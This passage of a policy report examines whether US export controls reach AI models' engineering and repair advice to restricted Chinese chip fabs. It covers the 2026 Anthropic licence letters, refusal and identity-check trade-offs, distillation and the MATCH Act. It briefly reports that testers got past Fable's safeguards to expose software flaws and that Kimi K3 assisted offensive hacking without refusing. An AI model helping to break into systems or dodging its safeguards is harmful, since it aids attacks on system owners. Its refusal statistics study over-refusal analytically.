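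Checking each answer for compliance looks close to impossible. Classifying a piece of technical information usually takes an expert hours. If a service gave 100,000 technical answers a day and each took two hours to classify, the developer would need 25,000 specialists working full time. The developer would also need to know each user's nationality and location, which users can lie about. In the Institute's examples, an answer sent to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, the same answer given to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and the law may forbid sending it to a Russian in Russia at all.

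The Institute asks the government to concentrate on the most sensitive technologies, tolerate some failures elsewhere, and consider what foreign models can already do. It does not want developers to refuse every question that touches a controlled field, because that would ruin the models for research and teaching and drive customers to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

### What the Institute's test showed

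The Institute also tested publicly available models from four leading American developers. It worked with a specialist who had once advised the State Department on which items fall under ITAR. They asked the models plain questions about several categories of military equipment, without trying to get round safeguards, and the specialist judged whether the answers would probably count as technical data. Every model produced such information in at least one category. The Institute has not published the categories, so that nobody can use the results as a guide.

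The Institute wanted a proof of concept rather than a benchmark, so it deliberately set a low threshold of "at least one category." If a test had eight categories and a model had an independent one in four chance of giving a controlled answer in each, it would give at least one about 90% of the time, even though on average it would give none in three-quarters of the categories. The result therefore establishes that American models can produce controlled information, but gives little indication of how often they do.

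The Institute's test provides even less evidence about know-how. Nobody built anything from the answers, so they may have contained errors that would stop the device from working. A wrong dimension makes a schematic useless to an engineer, but a lawyer might well classify it as if it were correct. Laboratory trials with novices found a similar gap between answers that score well and results at the bench, and the Institute assessed only the answers. The test also had no comparison group. Some of the "controlled" answers may have been available through an internet search, because ITAR recognises only certain channels of publication.

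The test also concerned the military list. Most rules on chipmaking machines belong to the Commerce Department, whose exclusion for published information is broader. A similar test on fab equipment might find fewer controlled answers, because publication on a web page would be enough to exclude them. The Institute does name "semiconductor fabrication techniques" among the things that future models may explain in detail. It describes the greatest danger as an on-call adviser that could work through a design with the user and troubleshoot it, which is close to the work of a vendor engineer.

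### The Fable and Mythos letters of June 2026

The first attempt to control a model through export law had a different origin. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order letting developers voluntarily show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. According to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, the order ruled out any compulsory licence for frontier models. The AI developer Anthropic had given officials an early look at its next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both have the same underlying abilities, but Fable 5 has more safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 goes only to selected organisations.

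On 12 June, three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) records that the government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier AI model.

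Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Companies normally learn of export rules from a published list or regulation. With an "is informed" letter, BIS privately tells one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence because of who might receive the item or what they might do with it. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All* explains that BIS may give the notice orally or in writing, and that the notice can cover items that would otherwise need no licence. The government had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need the review by other departments that licence applications go through.

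The concern was cyberattacks. A company, reportedly Amazon, had told officials that researchers could get past Fable's safeguards. Mayer Brown describes the abilities at issue as finding unknown software flaws and writing code that exploits them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the bypass method made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow method that exposed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Neither side suggested that the models had taught a foreign engineer to build or repair anything.

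The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. On 30 June the government lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that in return the company offered to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of methods that defeat safeguards.

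At the July hearing, a Democratic member asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward, given that the executive order was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

### Whether using a model is an export

The letter raised a legal question that the quick settlement did not resolve. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might claim to control: the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), particular dangerous answers, and any use of the running model.

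Weights are the easiest case, because someone can copy and send them. But the weights of a commercial model stay on the developer's servers, so a control on them would reach some foreign employees and almost no customers. Rozenshtein thinks the definition of technology arguably covers dangerous answers, since an answer can be "information necessary" to develop or use a controlled item. The June letter treated merely using a model as an export, but he finds it far from clear that it is one. He argues that to defend a ban on all foreign users, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards alone could not stop the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute.

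BIS's earlier opinions are an obstacle to the broad claim. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the bureau's website, under which remote use of software on an American server is not an export. The law firm Wiley restates their conditions in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The foreign user must not be able to download the software or be given code, a licence key or controlled technology.

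The last condition matters a great deal for engineering advice. A user who rents a program for calculating stress in a beam receives the result of their own calculation, but a user who asks a model how to restore a machine to its specification may receive information that counts as technology under the rules. The old opinions cover the use of a tool but not a controlled answer it produces, so they are a good defence against the June letter and a poor one against the Law Reform Institute.

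*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, makes the fullest case against the letter. Its argument depends on the meaning of "release". A deemed export requires someone to release technology to a foreigner, and BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item, or having potential access to technology, is not necessarily a release. A Fable user sees only replies, not the weights or source code. The essay also compares a model to object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can hardly read. Skilled people can reconstruct something like the original source code from object code, yet the rules on deemed exports don't cover it.

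Commerce would probably argue that a foreign laboratory can train a copy of a model by asking it enough questions. Developers call this distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing it. The essay's comparison is a convincing reply for most users, since distillation takes a huge number of queries and an ordinary customer sends few. It is less convincing for accounts that send millions, which a narrower order could have singled out.

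Other objections concern the two legal authorities Lutnick cited. One covers military intelligence services in a set of countries that includes China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. The other lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies. Mayer Brown adds that the letter named no controlled item whose development, production or use required the models. The regulations do list "models" among the forms technology can take, but the firm points out that the word has been there since at least 1996, when it cannot have meant AI models.

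The Harvard essay does not reject Rozenshtein's theory about answers in principle. It concedes that a model's provider obviously releases each answer to the user. It objects that the letter targeted the models instead of their answers, and that future answers are at most potential access. A later order that named a type of answer, such as repair guidance for a listed machine, would avoid most of this criticism.

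It might still face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the First Amendment's free speech protections may give some protection to a model's outputs. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the letter set aside, arguing among other things that the models count as informational material. The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of the pressure for a quick ruling.

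In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of items that the export rules already cover. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read it as a sign that legislators did not think BIS already had this power. The bill would help a government control use of a listed chip or program from abroad, but it would add little to the case for controlling a model's answers, which requires no new power if the Institute is right.

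The think tank R Street objects mostly on practical grounds. It argues that export controls can work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a numbered machine in a known building, and that a chatbot has none. Registration forms do not ask for nationality, cheap software disguises a user's location, and an American can pass an answer on to anyone. R Street also asks why the government did not restrict comparable models, and warns that foreign governments will now want AI systems that Washington cannot switch off.

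The claim about chokepoints goes too far. The rule on US persons led American engineers to leave Chinese fabs within days, though no numbered machine was involved. It worked because a handful of vendors employed the engineers and knew which customers, such as YMTC, they were being sent to. AI developers are just as few and as easy to find, but a developer whose model answers a question about a vacuum leak may not know whether it came from a memory fab in Wuhan or a university in Ohio.

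### The November rule on remote chips

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule regulating remote use of chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The rule targets a well-known way around the chip controls. A Chinese company that cannot import advanced American chips could rent time on them in another country, and a 2009 BIS opinion had said that selling such computing power was not an export.

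The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the centre will supply large amounts of computing to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to a subsidiary of one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Operators must add together the capacity of linked data centres. Those already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the public may comment until 19 January 2027.

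The threshold suits the training of large models much better than their use. A server with eight H100s can run a fairly large model for dozens of people at once and uses about 1% of the allowance. A fab could therefore give its maintenance staff an assistant running on rented chips abroad without coming near the limit. The new licence also applies to the chips, regardless of what the model tells the staff.

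The rule does affect engineering advice in two less direct ways. First, it formally removed 4E091, the classification for model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. Model weights no longer have their own entry on the Commerce list, so an order against a particular model would again need something like the June letter. Second, the rule tightened the conditions for chip factories abroad, which pushes Chinese chip designers towards Chinese fabs. Biren, a Shanghai designer of AI chips, said it had already replaced the affected components and services with domestic or in-house ones, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). If more orders go to fabs that lack vendor support, the know-how those fabs need becomes more valuable.

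### How far this reaches engineering advice

Neither the June letters nor the November rule deals with advice on building or repairing machines. The definitions of technology probably cover some of it already, but as far as is publicly known, BIS has not applied them to a model's answer. The table gives a rough reading of how the definitions would classify four answers to an engineer at an advanced Chinese fab.

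| What the assistant provides | Probable status under the Commerce rules | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A textbook account of how plasma etching works | Free | Published |
| A new process worked out from many public papers | Disputed | The Institute says that such a combination can be new, unpublished information |
| A diagnosis from the fab's own logs | Unclear, possibly controlled | Unpublished, but the information may not be "required" for a listed item |
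| Details from a toolmaker's confidential drawings | Controlled | Unpublished, and specific to the machine |

The third row matters most for fabs that have lost their vendors. Earlier evidence suggested that an assistant adds most when it reasons about private records that no book contains. Such an answer exists only in one conversation, so it cannot be "published". Whether the rules control it then depends on the term "required" and on the rule for advanced fabs, which looks like the easier fit. The separate rule on US persons might also apply if a model's repair advice counts as servicing.

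The last row mainly concerns toolmakers. A general chatbot should have no confidential drawings unless a user supplies them, but a toolmaker's own assistant may have all of the company's. The law on such an assistant is hardly in doubt. If it quotes a controlled drawing to a foreign employee in California, the company has made a deemed export, just as if a colleague had opened the file. The Law Reform Institute recommends that AI laboratories manage the same risk among their own staff with "technology control plans", which universities and defence contractors have long used. Under such a plan, an organisation limits who can log in, records each exchange and trains employees in the rules.

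BIS could extend its controls quickly, for example with a new "is informed" letter requiring a licence for repair advice to named Chinese fabs. A developer could comply far more easily than Anthropic could in June, by closing those fabs' accounts. It would have much more trouble recognising one of their process engineers who logged in from home under a private address.

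## 2025 to 2026: What AI developers refuse, and what refusal can withhold

AI developers already refuse some requests and some customers without any order from BIS. A developer could extend these refusals to repair advice for restricted fabs. In late 2026 the leading developers' published rules dealt mainly with weapons and hacking, and those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek did not mention chipmaking.

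### What the published policies cover

Developers publish usage policies that list what customers may not do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* goes into the most detail on weapons. Its ban on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons extends to their precursors, their delivery and "weapons-critical technology" such as uranium enrichment. It also bans breaking into computer systems without the owner's permission. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar weapons development and malicious hacking in a line each. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and more general. It bans terrorism, malware and illegal activities but does not mention nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

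Chinese developers have comparable rules. DeepSeek's *Terms of Use* (2026) bars instructions for crimes, network intrusion and uses that could seriously harm health or society. The code of conduct in Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) has similar bans, which do not include chipmaking.

| Developer | Chemical, biological and nuclear help | Cyberattacks | Export controls | Chipmaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
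| Anthropic | Barred in detail | Barred without the owner's permission | Named only in connection with weapons | Not named |
| OpenAI | Barred | Barred | Not named | Not named |
| Google | Only general bans on terrorism and illegal acts | Malware barred | Not named | Not named |
| DeepSeek | Only general bans on crimes and dangerous uses | Barred | User must obey all that apply | Not named |

Anthropic and Google also forbid customers to break the law, but this does little to support a servicing ban, because the American rules fall mainly on the supplier. An engineer in Wuhan who asks how to repair an etching machine may not be breaking any law. DeepSeek makes users solely responsible for complying with export controls and tells them not to enter information that needs an export licence. Taken literally, that would bar an engineer from pasting in a controlled American manual. But Chinese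 law governs the contract, and DeepSeek has little reason to enforce American rules against a Chinese fab.

Anthropic and OpenAI come closer to protecting toolmakers by forbidding customers to infringe intellectual property, which would probably rule out uploading a stolen service manual. Anthropic also has rules for factory machinery, but their purpose is safety. If a model controls industrial equipment that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to stop it, and something other than the model must enforce the operating limits. The rules do not apply when the model only monitors equipment, or when a qualified person reviews its commands before the machine runs them. Most of the fab assistants described earlier would fall under these exceptions.

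Developers' risk testing reflects the same priorities. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the company assesses its most capable models for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for sabotage, loss of control and harmful manipulation. These could injure many people directly, whereas controls on chipmaking protect a technological lead, which developers have mostly treated as the government's responsibility.

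### How a developer can withhold help

To refuse by topic, developers train a model to decline certain requests and add filters that scan questions and answers. This works best when the wording of a request reveals its subject and few people have a lawful reason to ask. Even then, the filters block some legitimate work. Anthropic notes that a blocked answer does not in itself mean the user broke a rule.

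Checking who the user is can reduce that drawback. Anthropic has verification programmes through which users in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for less restrictive safeguards. OpenAI grants exceptions to partners case by case. Toolmakers know which fabs they may serve and could vouch for them, so a similar programme for chipmaking machines is conceivable. Neither company's usage policy mentions one.

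Developers can also exclude whole countries, or companies that those countries' firms own. American developers do not officially offer their chatbots in China, but Chinese groups had kept access through foreign subsidiaries, a growing number of them in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in regions it does not serve. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* calls this a first for a major American AI company. The ban also covers customers who reach Anthropic's models through a cloud provider. Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments could compel the barred companies to share data or work with intelligence agencies. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) adds that Anthropic feared military use through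 subsidiaries. Anthropic estimated the effect on its revenue at the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

The ownership ban and the export controls cover different groups. Anthropic excludes a Chinese bakery chain as well as SMIC. Its regional limits also exclude engineers at Samsung's memory fab in Xi'an, although the American presumption of denial does not apply to such foreign-owned fabs. The ownership rule does not cover a joint venture in which a Chinese firm owns exactly half. An independent engineer in Malaysia who repairs machines for Chinese fabs could probably open an account, though Anthropic forbids customers to pass on access to anyone it excludes.

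Account monitoring can reveal misuse that isn't apparent from any single question. According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company looks for misuse with automated systems and human reviewers. Anthropic may warn a suspected offender, slow down the account or close it. OpenAI now requires its approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, since it would otherwise know little about those users. Some people still evade these measures by disguising their location, borrowing accounts or finding ways round a refusal.

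### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also remove documents on a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model learns less about it. This matters most for open-weight models, because the developer cannot monitor or update the copies that other people run.

Moonshot measured the effect of filtering when it introduced its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and the model's simulated practice tasks, but kept general coding. Moonshot then compared the filtered model with a similar version trained without these cuts, testing how well each could find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. The table adds two scores from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1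 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor from July 2026 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% |

The unfiltered version scored 57.2 points higher than the predecessor, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. The released model fails twice as many tasks as the unfiltered one, but most of the improvement remained, probably because hacking draws heavily on the general coding ability that Moonshot wanted to keep. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the released model scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

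Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep its open weights from extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The filter kept K3.1 Pro from overtaking DeepSeek's open model on this test. A week earlier, China had proposed its own export controls, which would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws.

Filtering training data would probably do less to prevent repair advice. The physics of vacuum, heat and gas flow is part of ordinary engineering, so removing it would make a model worse for all its users. Confidential details of a toolmaker's machines should not be in public training text anyway. A fab's engineers can also give the model their manuals and logs, so it can reason about a machine that was not in its training data.

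### A question about a pump

Suppose an engineer asks what to check first on a vacuum pump that is slower than it was last month. The engineer could work at a chip fab in Arizona, a restricted fab in Wuhan, a hospital or a firm that freeze-dries coffee, and the question would be worded the same way. DeepSeek (2025), in its terms for companies that build on its models, describes its services as neutral technology that "cannot determine the intended purpose and use". The clause benefits DeepSeek by shifting responsibility to customers, but it is accurate for a question like this one.

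A request for help with a nerve agent differs from one about the pump because the subject reveals the likely purpose, few people have a lawful reason to ask, and a single good answer could do great harm. Nearly everyone who asks about the pump has a lawful reason, and one answer does little for anyone's chip production. The distinction is less clear in biology, much of which is both useful and dangerous, so Anthropic has a verification programme for life scientists.

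To estimate the effects with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 people ask the pump question in a month, 20 of them at restricted fabs, and a good answer saves each person an hour compared with the other help they have. The last row of the table assumes an identity check that catches 90% of the people at restricted fabs and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| Policy | Hours lost by lawful users | Hours denied to restricted fabs | Lawful hours lost per hour denied |
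|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 0 | 0 | |
| Refuse everyone | 9,980 | 20 | 499 |
| Refuse accounts that fail an identity check | about 100 | 18 | about 5.5 |

Answering everyone gives restricted fabs 20 hours of help that the controls were meant to withhold. Refusing everyone is worthwhile only if denying a restricted fab one hour of help matters about 500 times as much as an hour lost elsewhere. If 200 of the 10,000 people worked at restricted fabs, it would still have to matter 49 times as much. The identity check lowers the ratio to between five and six. A government worried about advanced chips might well accept that, although about 85% of the people refused would be lawful users.

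Open-weight models, which are often said to make refusal pointless, reduce its effectiveness and its harm in the same proportion, unless restricted fabs and lawful users differ in how easily they can switch. If everyone could switch to a free model that is nine-tenths as useful, refusing everyone would deny restricted fabs only two hours and lawful users only 998. Lawful users would still lose 499 hours for each hour denied to restricted fabs.

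A repair usually takes many questions. The engineer may go on to ask which of two causes is more likely, whether an earlier fault could be connected, and how to tell whether the fix worked. A textbook or a colleague could supply any one of these answers, but together they may amount to much of what a vendor engineer does on a visit. A refusal rule applied to each answer separately does not account for this combined help.

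Monitoring can, up to a point. Suppose that 1 account in 100 belongs to a chip fab, and that each question is three times as likely to come from a fab engineer as from anyone else. If the questions are independent pieces of evidence, then

odds that the account belongs to a fab = 3ⁿ / 99

after n questions. The probability is about 3% after one question and 88% after six. But this identifies a fab, not a restricted fab. In the example, 100 of the 10,000 people work at chip fabs and only 20 of those at restricted ones. Engineers at the other fabs have similar machines and similar trouble with them, so a developer who closed every account that looked like a fab would be wrong about four times in five. Only information about the customer, such as the employer, the location or the source of payment, can separate the two groups.

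### Chinese open-weight models in late 2026

When a model refuses, a fab loses only the help that model could have given beyond the best one the fab can still use. For a Chinese fab in late 2026, that alternative was likely to be a Chinese open-weight model. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its weights later that month. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* reports that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beat the other models tested. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights on 4 November. In early December, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in a ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

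K3 did less well in independent tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American government testing institutes, found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that it also lagged in mathematics, although it scored close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the British institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Nobody has published a comparison on diagnosing faults in chip machines. If the long investigations this requires are more like the harder tests than the popular benchmarks, the best closed models could still help a fab much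 more than an open one.

In other ways, open weights suit a fab well. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the extra conditions in K3's licence apply to large commercial services, not to a company's internal use. The weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, and can run on computers with no outside connection. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3 would need at least 18 of them, which would fit in three ordinary eight-GPU servers. A Chinese fab could instead use a larger number of domestic chips. The hardware would be a small expense for a company with SMIC's revenue. Since fabs already keep their wafer images off outside cloud services, many restricted fabs might choose to run a model on their own premises even if American developers would serve them.

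Chinese developers are also unlikely to refuse such work. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'*, reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking in the joint British and American tests. A model that helps with hacking is unlikely to refuse a question about a slow pump. Moonshot AI also advertises K3's engineering ability with a demonstration in which K3 designed a chip to run a very small AI model.

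### The dispute over distillation

Refusal also affects what other developers can copy through distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Companies often distill their own models to make small, cheap versions, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba and DeepSeek of "illicit" distillation, and that American politicians are looking for ways to stop it. Anthropic's accusations involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable on an industrial scale to improve K3.

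Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents and found that distillation had spread from academic research into commercial development, according to International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026). Some companies were writing software to automate it, while specialist workers prepared the training material.

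How much it contributed to K3 is less clear. According to The Decoder, K3's weakness at hacking supports the accusation, which would make sense if K3 had learned from a model that refuses most such requests. But K3 might equally have been weak because Moonshot had not trained it much on the subject. Fable had also been on general release for less than three weeks in total when K3 appeared, because it was withdrawn in June. Moonshot could have collected many answers in that time, and older Claude models had been available for much longer, but it is hard to attribute most of K3's ability to Fable.

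Developers disagree about whether customers may use their models to develop other models. OpenAI's November policy bars the use of its models to write, score or select training material for competing models, on the ground that distillation can pass on abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic forbids training on its outputs without permission. Moonshot bars customers from using Kimi to develop competing models without authorisation, while DeepSeek expressly allows distillation.

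For engineering advice, distillation matters most because it passes on general skill at reasoning through a problem. An engineer who supplies the manual and the log needs that skill from an assistant more than any particular fact about the machine. A developer could refuse every question about chipmaking machines, and other models could still learn the skill from its answers about car engines and computer code. Preventing that would require stopping distillation altogether, which is a much larger task than refusing to serve a few dozen fabs.

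### The arguments for and against refusing

The best argument for refusing is that the government withdrew American engineers from certain fabs, and a developer that answers those fabs' repair questions partly reverses that decision and earns money by doing so. Lam and KLA gave up business to comply, and it is hard to see why a software company should be free to sell a substitute for their staff. Even weak help matters, since an engineer who advised a restricted fab by telephone would not be excused because the advice was mediocre. An assistant can also serve every restricted fab at once.

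Supporters of this view can ask developers to close the accounts of known fabs, their subsidiaries and their repair contractors instead of refusing pump questions from everybody. That would have little effect on lawful users. It would also reduce the developer's legal risk, which Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, consider a useful incentive for companies to test their models carefully. A developer gets little legal protection from not asking who its customers are, because the Commerce rules can treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge.

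However, when a developer closes the accounts of named fabs, it withholds only what its model offers beyond one the fabs can run themselves, and any attempt to withhold more also affects other people. To catch an engineer who writes from a personal account, the developer has to check where all its users work or refuse the subject entirely. Refusing the subject would deny engineers in American, European and Taiwanese fabs help with lawful work. Junior staff and small firms would probably lose the most, if the customer-support study is a guide, because the least experienced agents in it gained the most from their assistant. Some of the people refused would move to Chinese models, and Chinese developers would learn from their questions where those models fall short.

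Refusals are also difficult to test in this field. Someone has to judge whether an answer would help to repair a controlled machine, and many of the people who could do so are Dutch or Japanese. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the same difficulty in biology, where showing controlled test results to a foreign expert can require a licence that takes a month or more to get. OpenAI complained to the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". A developer might refuse too much because it could not lawfully find out which answers would help.

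Much of the disagreement is about how much better the best closed models are than open ones for engineers who already have their own manuals and logs. If the difference is small, excluding restricted companies keeps developers in line with government policy but does little to slow the fabs. If it is large, perhaps because a closed model can run a long investigation by itself, exclusion withholds something valuable, and stricter identity checks become easier to justify. Refusing to discuss the subject at all seems a poor choice either way, because lawful users would outnumber restricted ones by hundreds to one.

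## 2026: How long controls on know-how can last

Even if every AI developer refused to help them, restricted Chinese fabs could still get help from ASML and Tokyo Electron. American engineers left in 2022, but Dutch and Japanese companies may still service machines at fabs that make advanced chips. In 2026 members of Congress tried to end this with the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. Much of the dispute over the bill is about how long China would take to manage without these vendors, which depends partly on how good AI assistants become at diagnosing faults.

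### What the MATCH Act would do

Republicans and Democrats introduced the bill in both houses on 2 April 2026, and its text has changed several times. A March draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), would have set a "licensing policy of denial" for servicing at the listed fabs. The version a House committee considered on 22 April, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would require only a licence. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* attributes such changes to objections from allies and American technology companies. The scaled-back bill kept a new restriction on sales of ASML's immersion DUV machines anywhere in China.

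Under the April version, the Commerce and State Departments would have 90 days to list the machines and fabs that matter most. A machine would qualify if no "country of concern" (a group that includes China and Russia) mass-produces one as good as the market leader's. The fabs would include Chinese-owned ones that make advanced chips and restricted facilities of SMIC, YMTC and the memory maker CXMT. The list would also include Chinese toolmakers.

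American diplomats would then ask allies to adopt matching rules, with a presumption of denial for sales to those facilities and a licence requirement for servicing. After 240 days, which officials could extend once by up to 60, the United States would apply its own rules to machines from any country that had not agreed. Press reports usually give the deadline as 150 days. The legal basis would be the machines' dependence on American technology, and the bill covers any foreign machine with any controlled American content. ASML's lithography machines, for example, use light sources from its Californian subsidiary Cymer. BIS would also send "is informed" letters to the heads of foreign toolmakers, as it did to Anthropic in June.

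*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) says the Senate version would cut off servicing altogether, but *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, finds the House and Senate versions identical in substance. Any difference may matter little in practice, because officials could refuse every licence.

The April version defines servicing broadly, covering both remote and on-site work and including diagnosis, troubleshooting, training, process adjustments and the "transfer of industry best practices for maintenance". ASML therefore could not avoid the rule by replacing its engineers with a chatbot. The definition does not specify a kind of provider, so BIS might try to apply it to a general AI developer whose model troubleshoots a restricted fab's scanner. BIS would first have to decide that a model's answer counts as servicing, and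 the definition does not mention AI.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, and senators put it into their version of the annual defence bill. Chalfant (2026), in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, reported in August that the White House and the technology industry opposed it. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had called the proposal too broad and warned that Congress might leave it out of the defence bill and return to it the following year. Congress aimed to pass the defence bill by the end of December.

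### Objections from The Hague and Brussels

The Dutch government argues that each country should decide its own export controls. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). If the US bill passes, his government plans to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the European Union, according to the Global Times article *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, similarly holds that allies should agree on controls through consultation. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) reports that the Dutch would rather license exports case by case.

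This quarrel has a precedent. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the firms to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk recalls the episode but considers the parallel imperfect, because Washington has negotiated over chip machines for years and the Dutch and Japanese already accept some American jurisdiction over the machines when it helps to stop smuggling.

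ASML declined to comment to Reuters on the scaled-back bill, but it has a clear commercial interest, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), citing the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, puts the usual estimate of lost service revenue at $1 billion to $1.5 billion and the total Chinese sales at risk at up to $9 billion. In 2026 China also adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign firms that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If American law required ASML to stop servicing a Chinese fab, the company might break Chinese law by complying.

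Supporters of the bill defend it as fair because Lam, KLA and Applied Materials gave up servicing advanced Chinese fabs in 2022, while their Dutch and Japanese rivals did not. But some European objections concern the bill's effects as well as sovereignty or money. Members of the Dutch parliament warned Congress in a letter that the bill could undermine the lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

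### What allied servicing keeps running

Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative Washington think tank, argue for restricting servicing in *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026). They estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 of the 129 immersion machines that ASML shipped in 2024. Each can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, or up to 2.4 million a year running nonstop. They calculate that those 90 machines could support several million 7 nm wafers, even though multipatterning makes each wafer take one and a half to two times as much scanner time as it would at TSMC.

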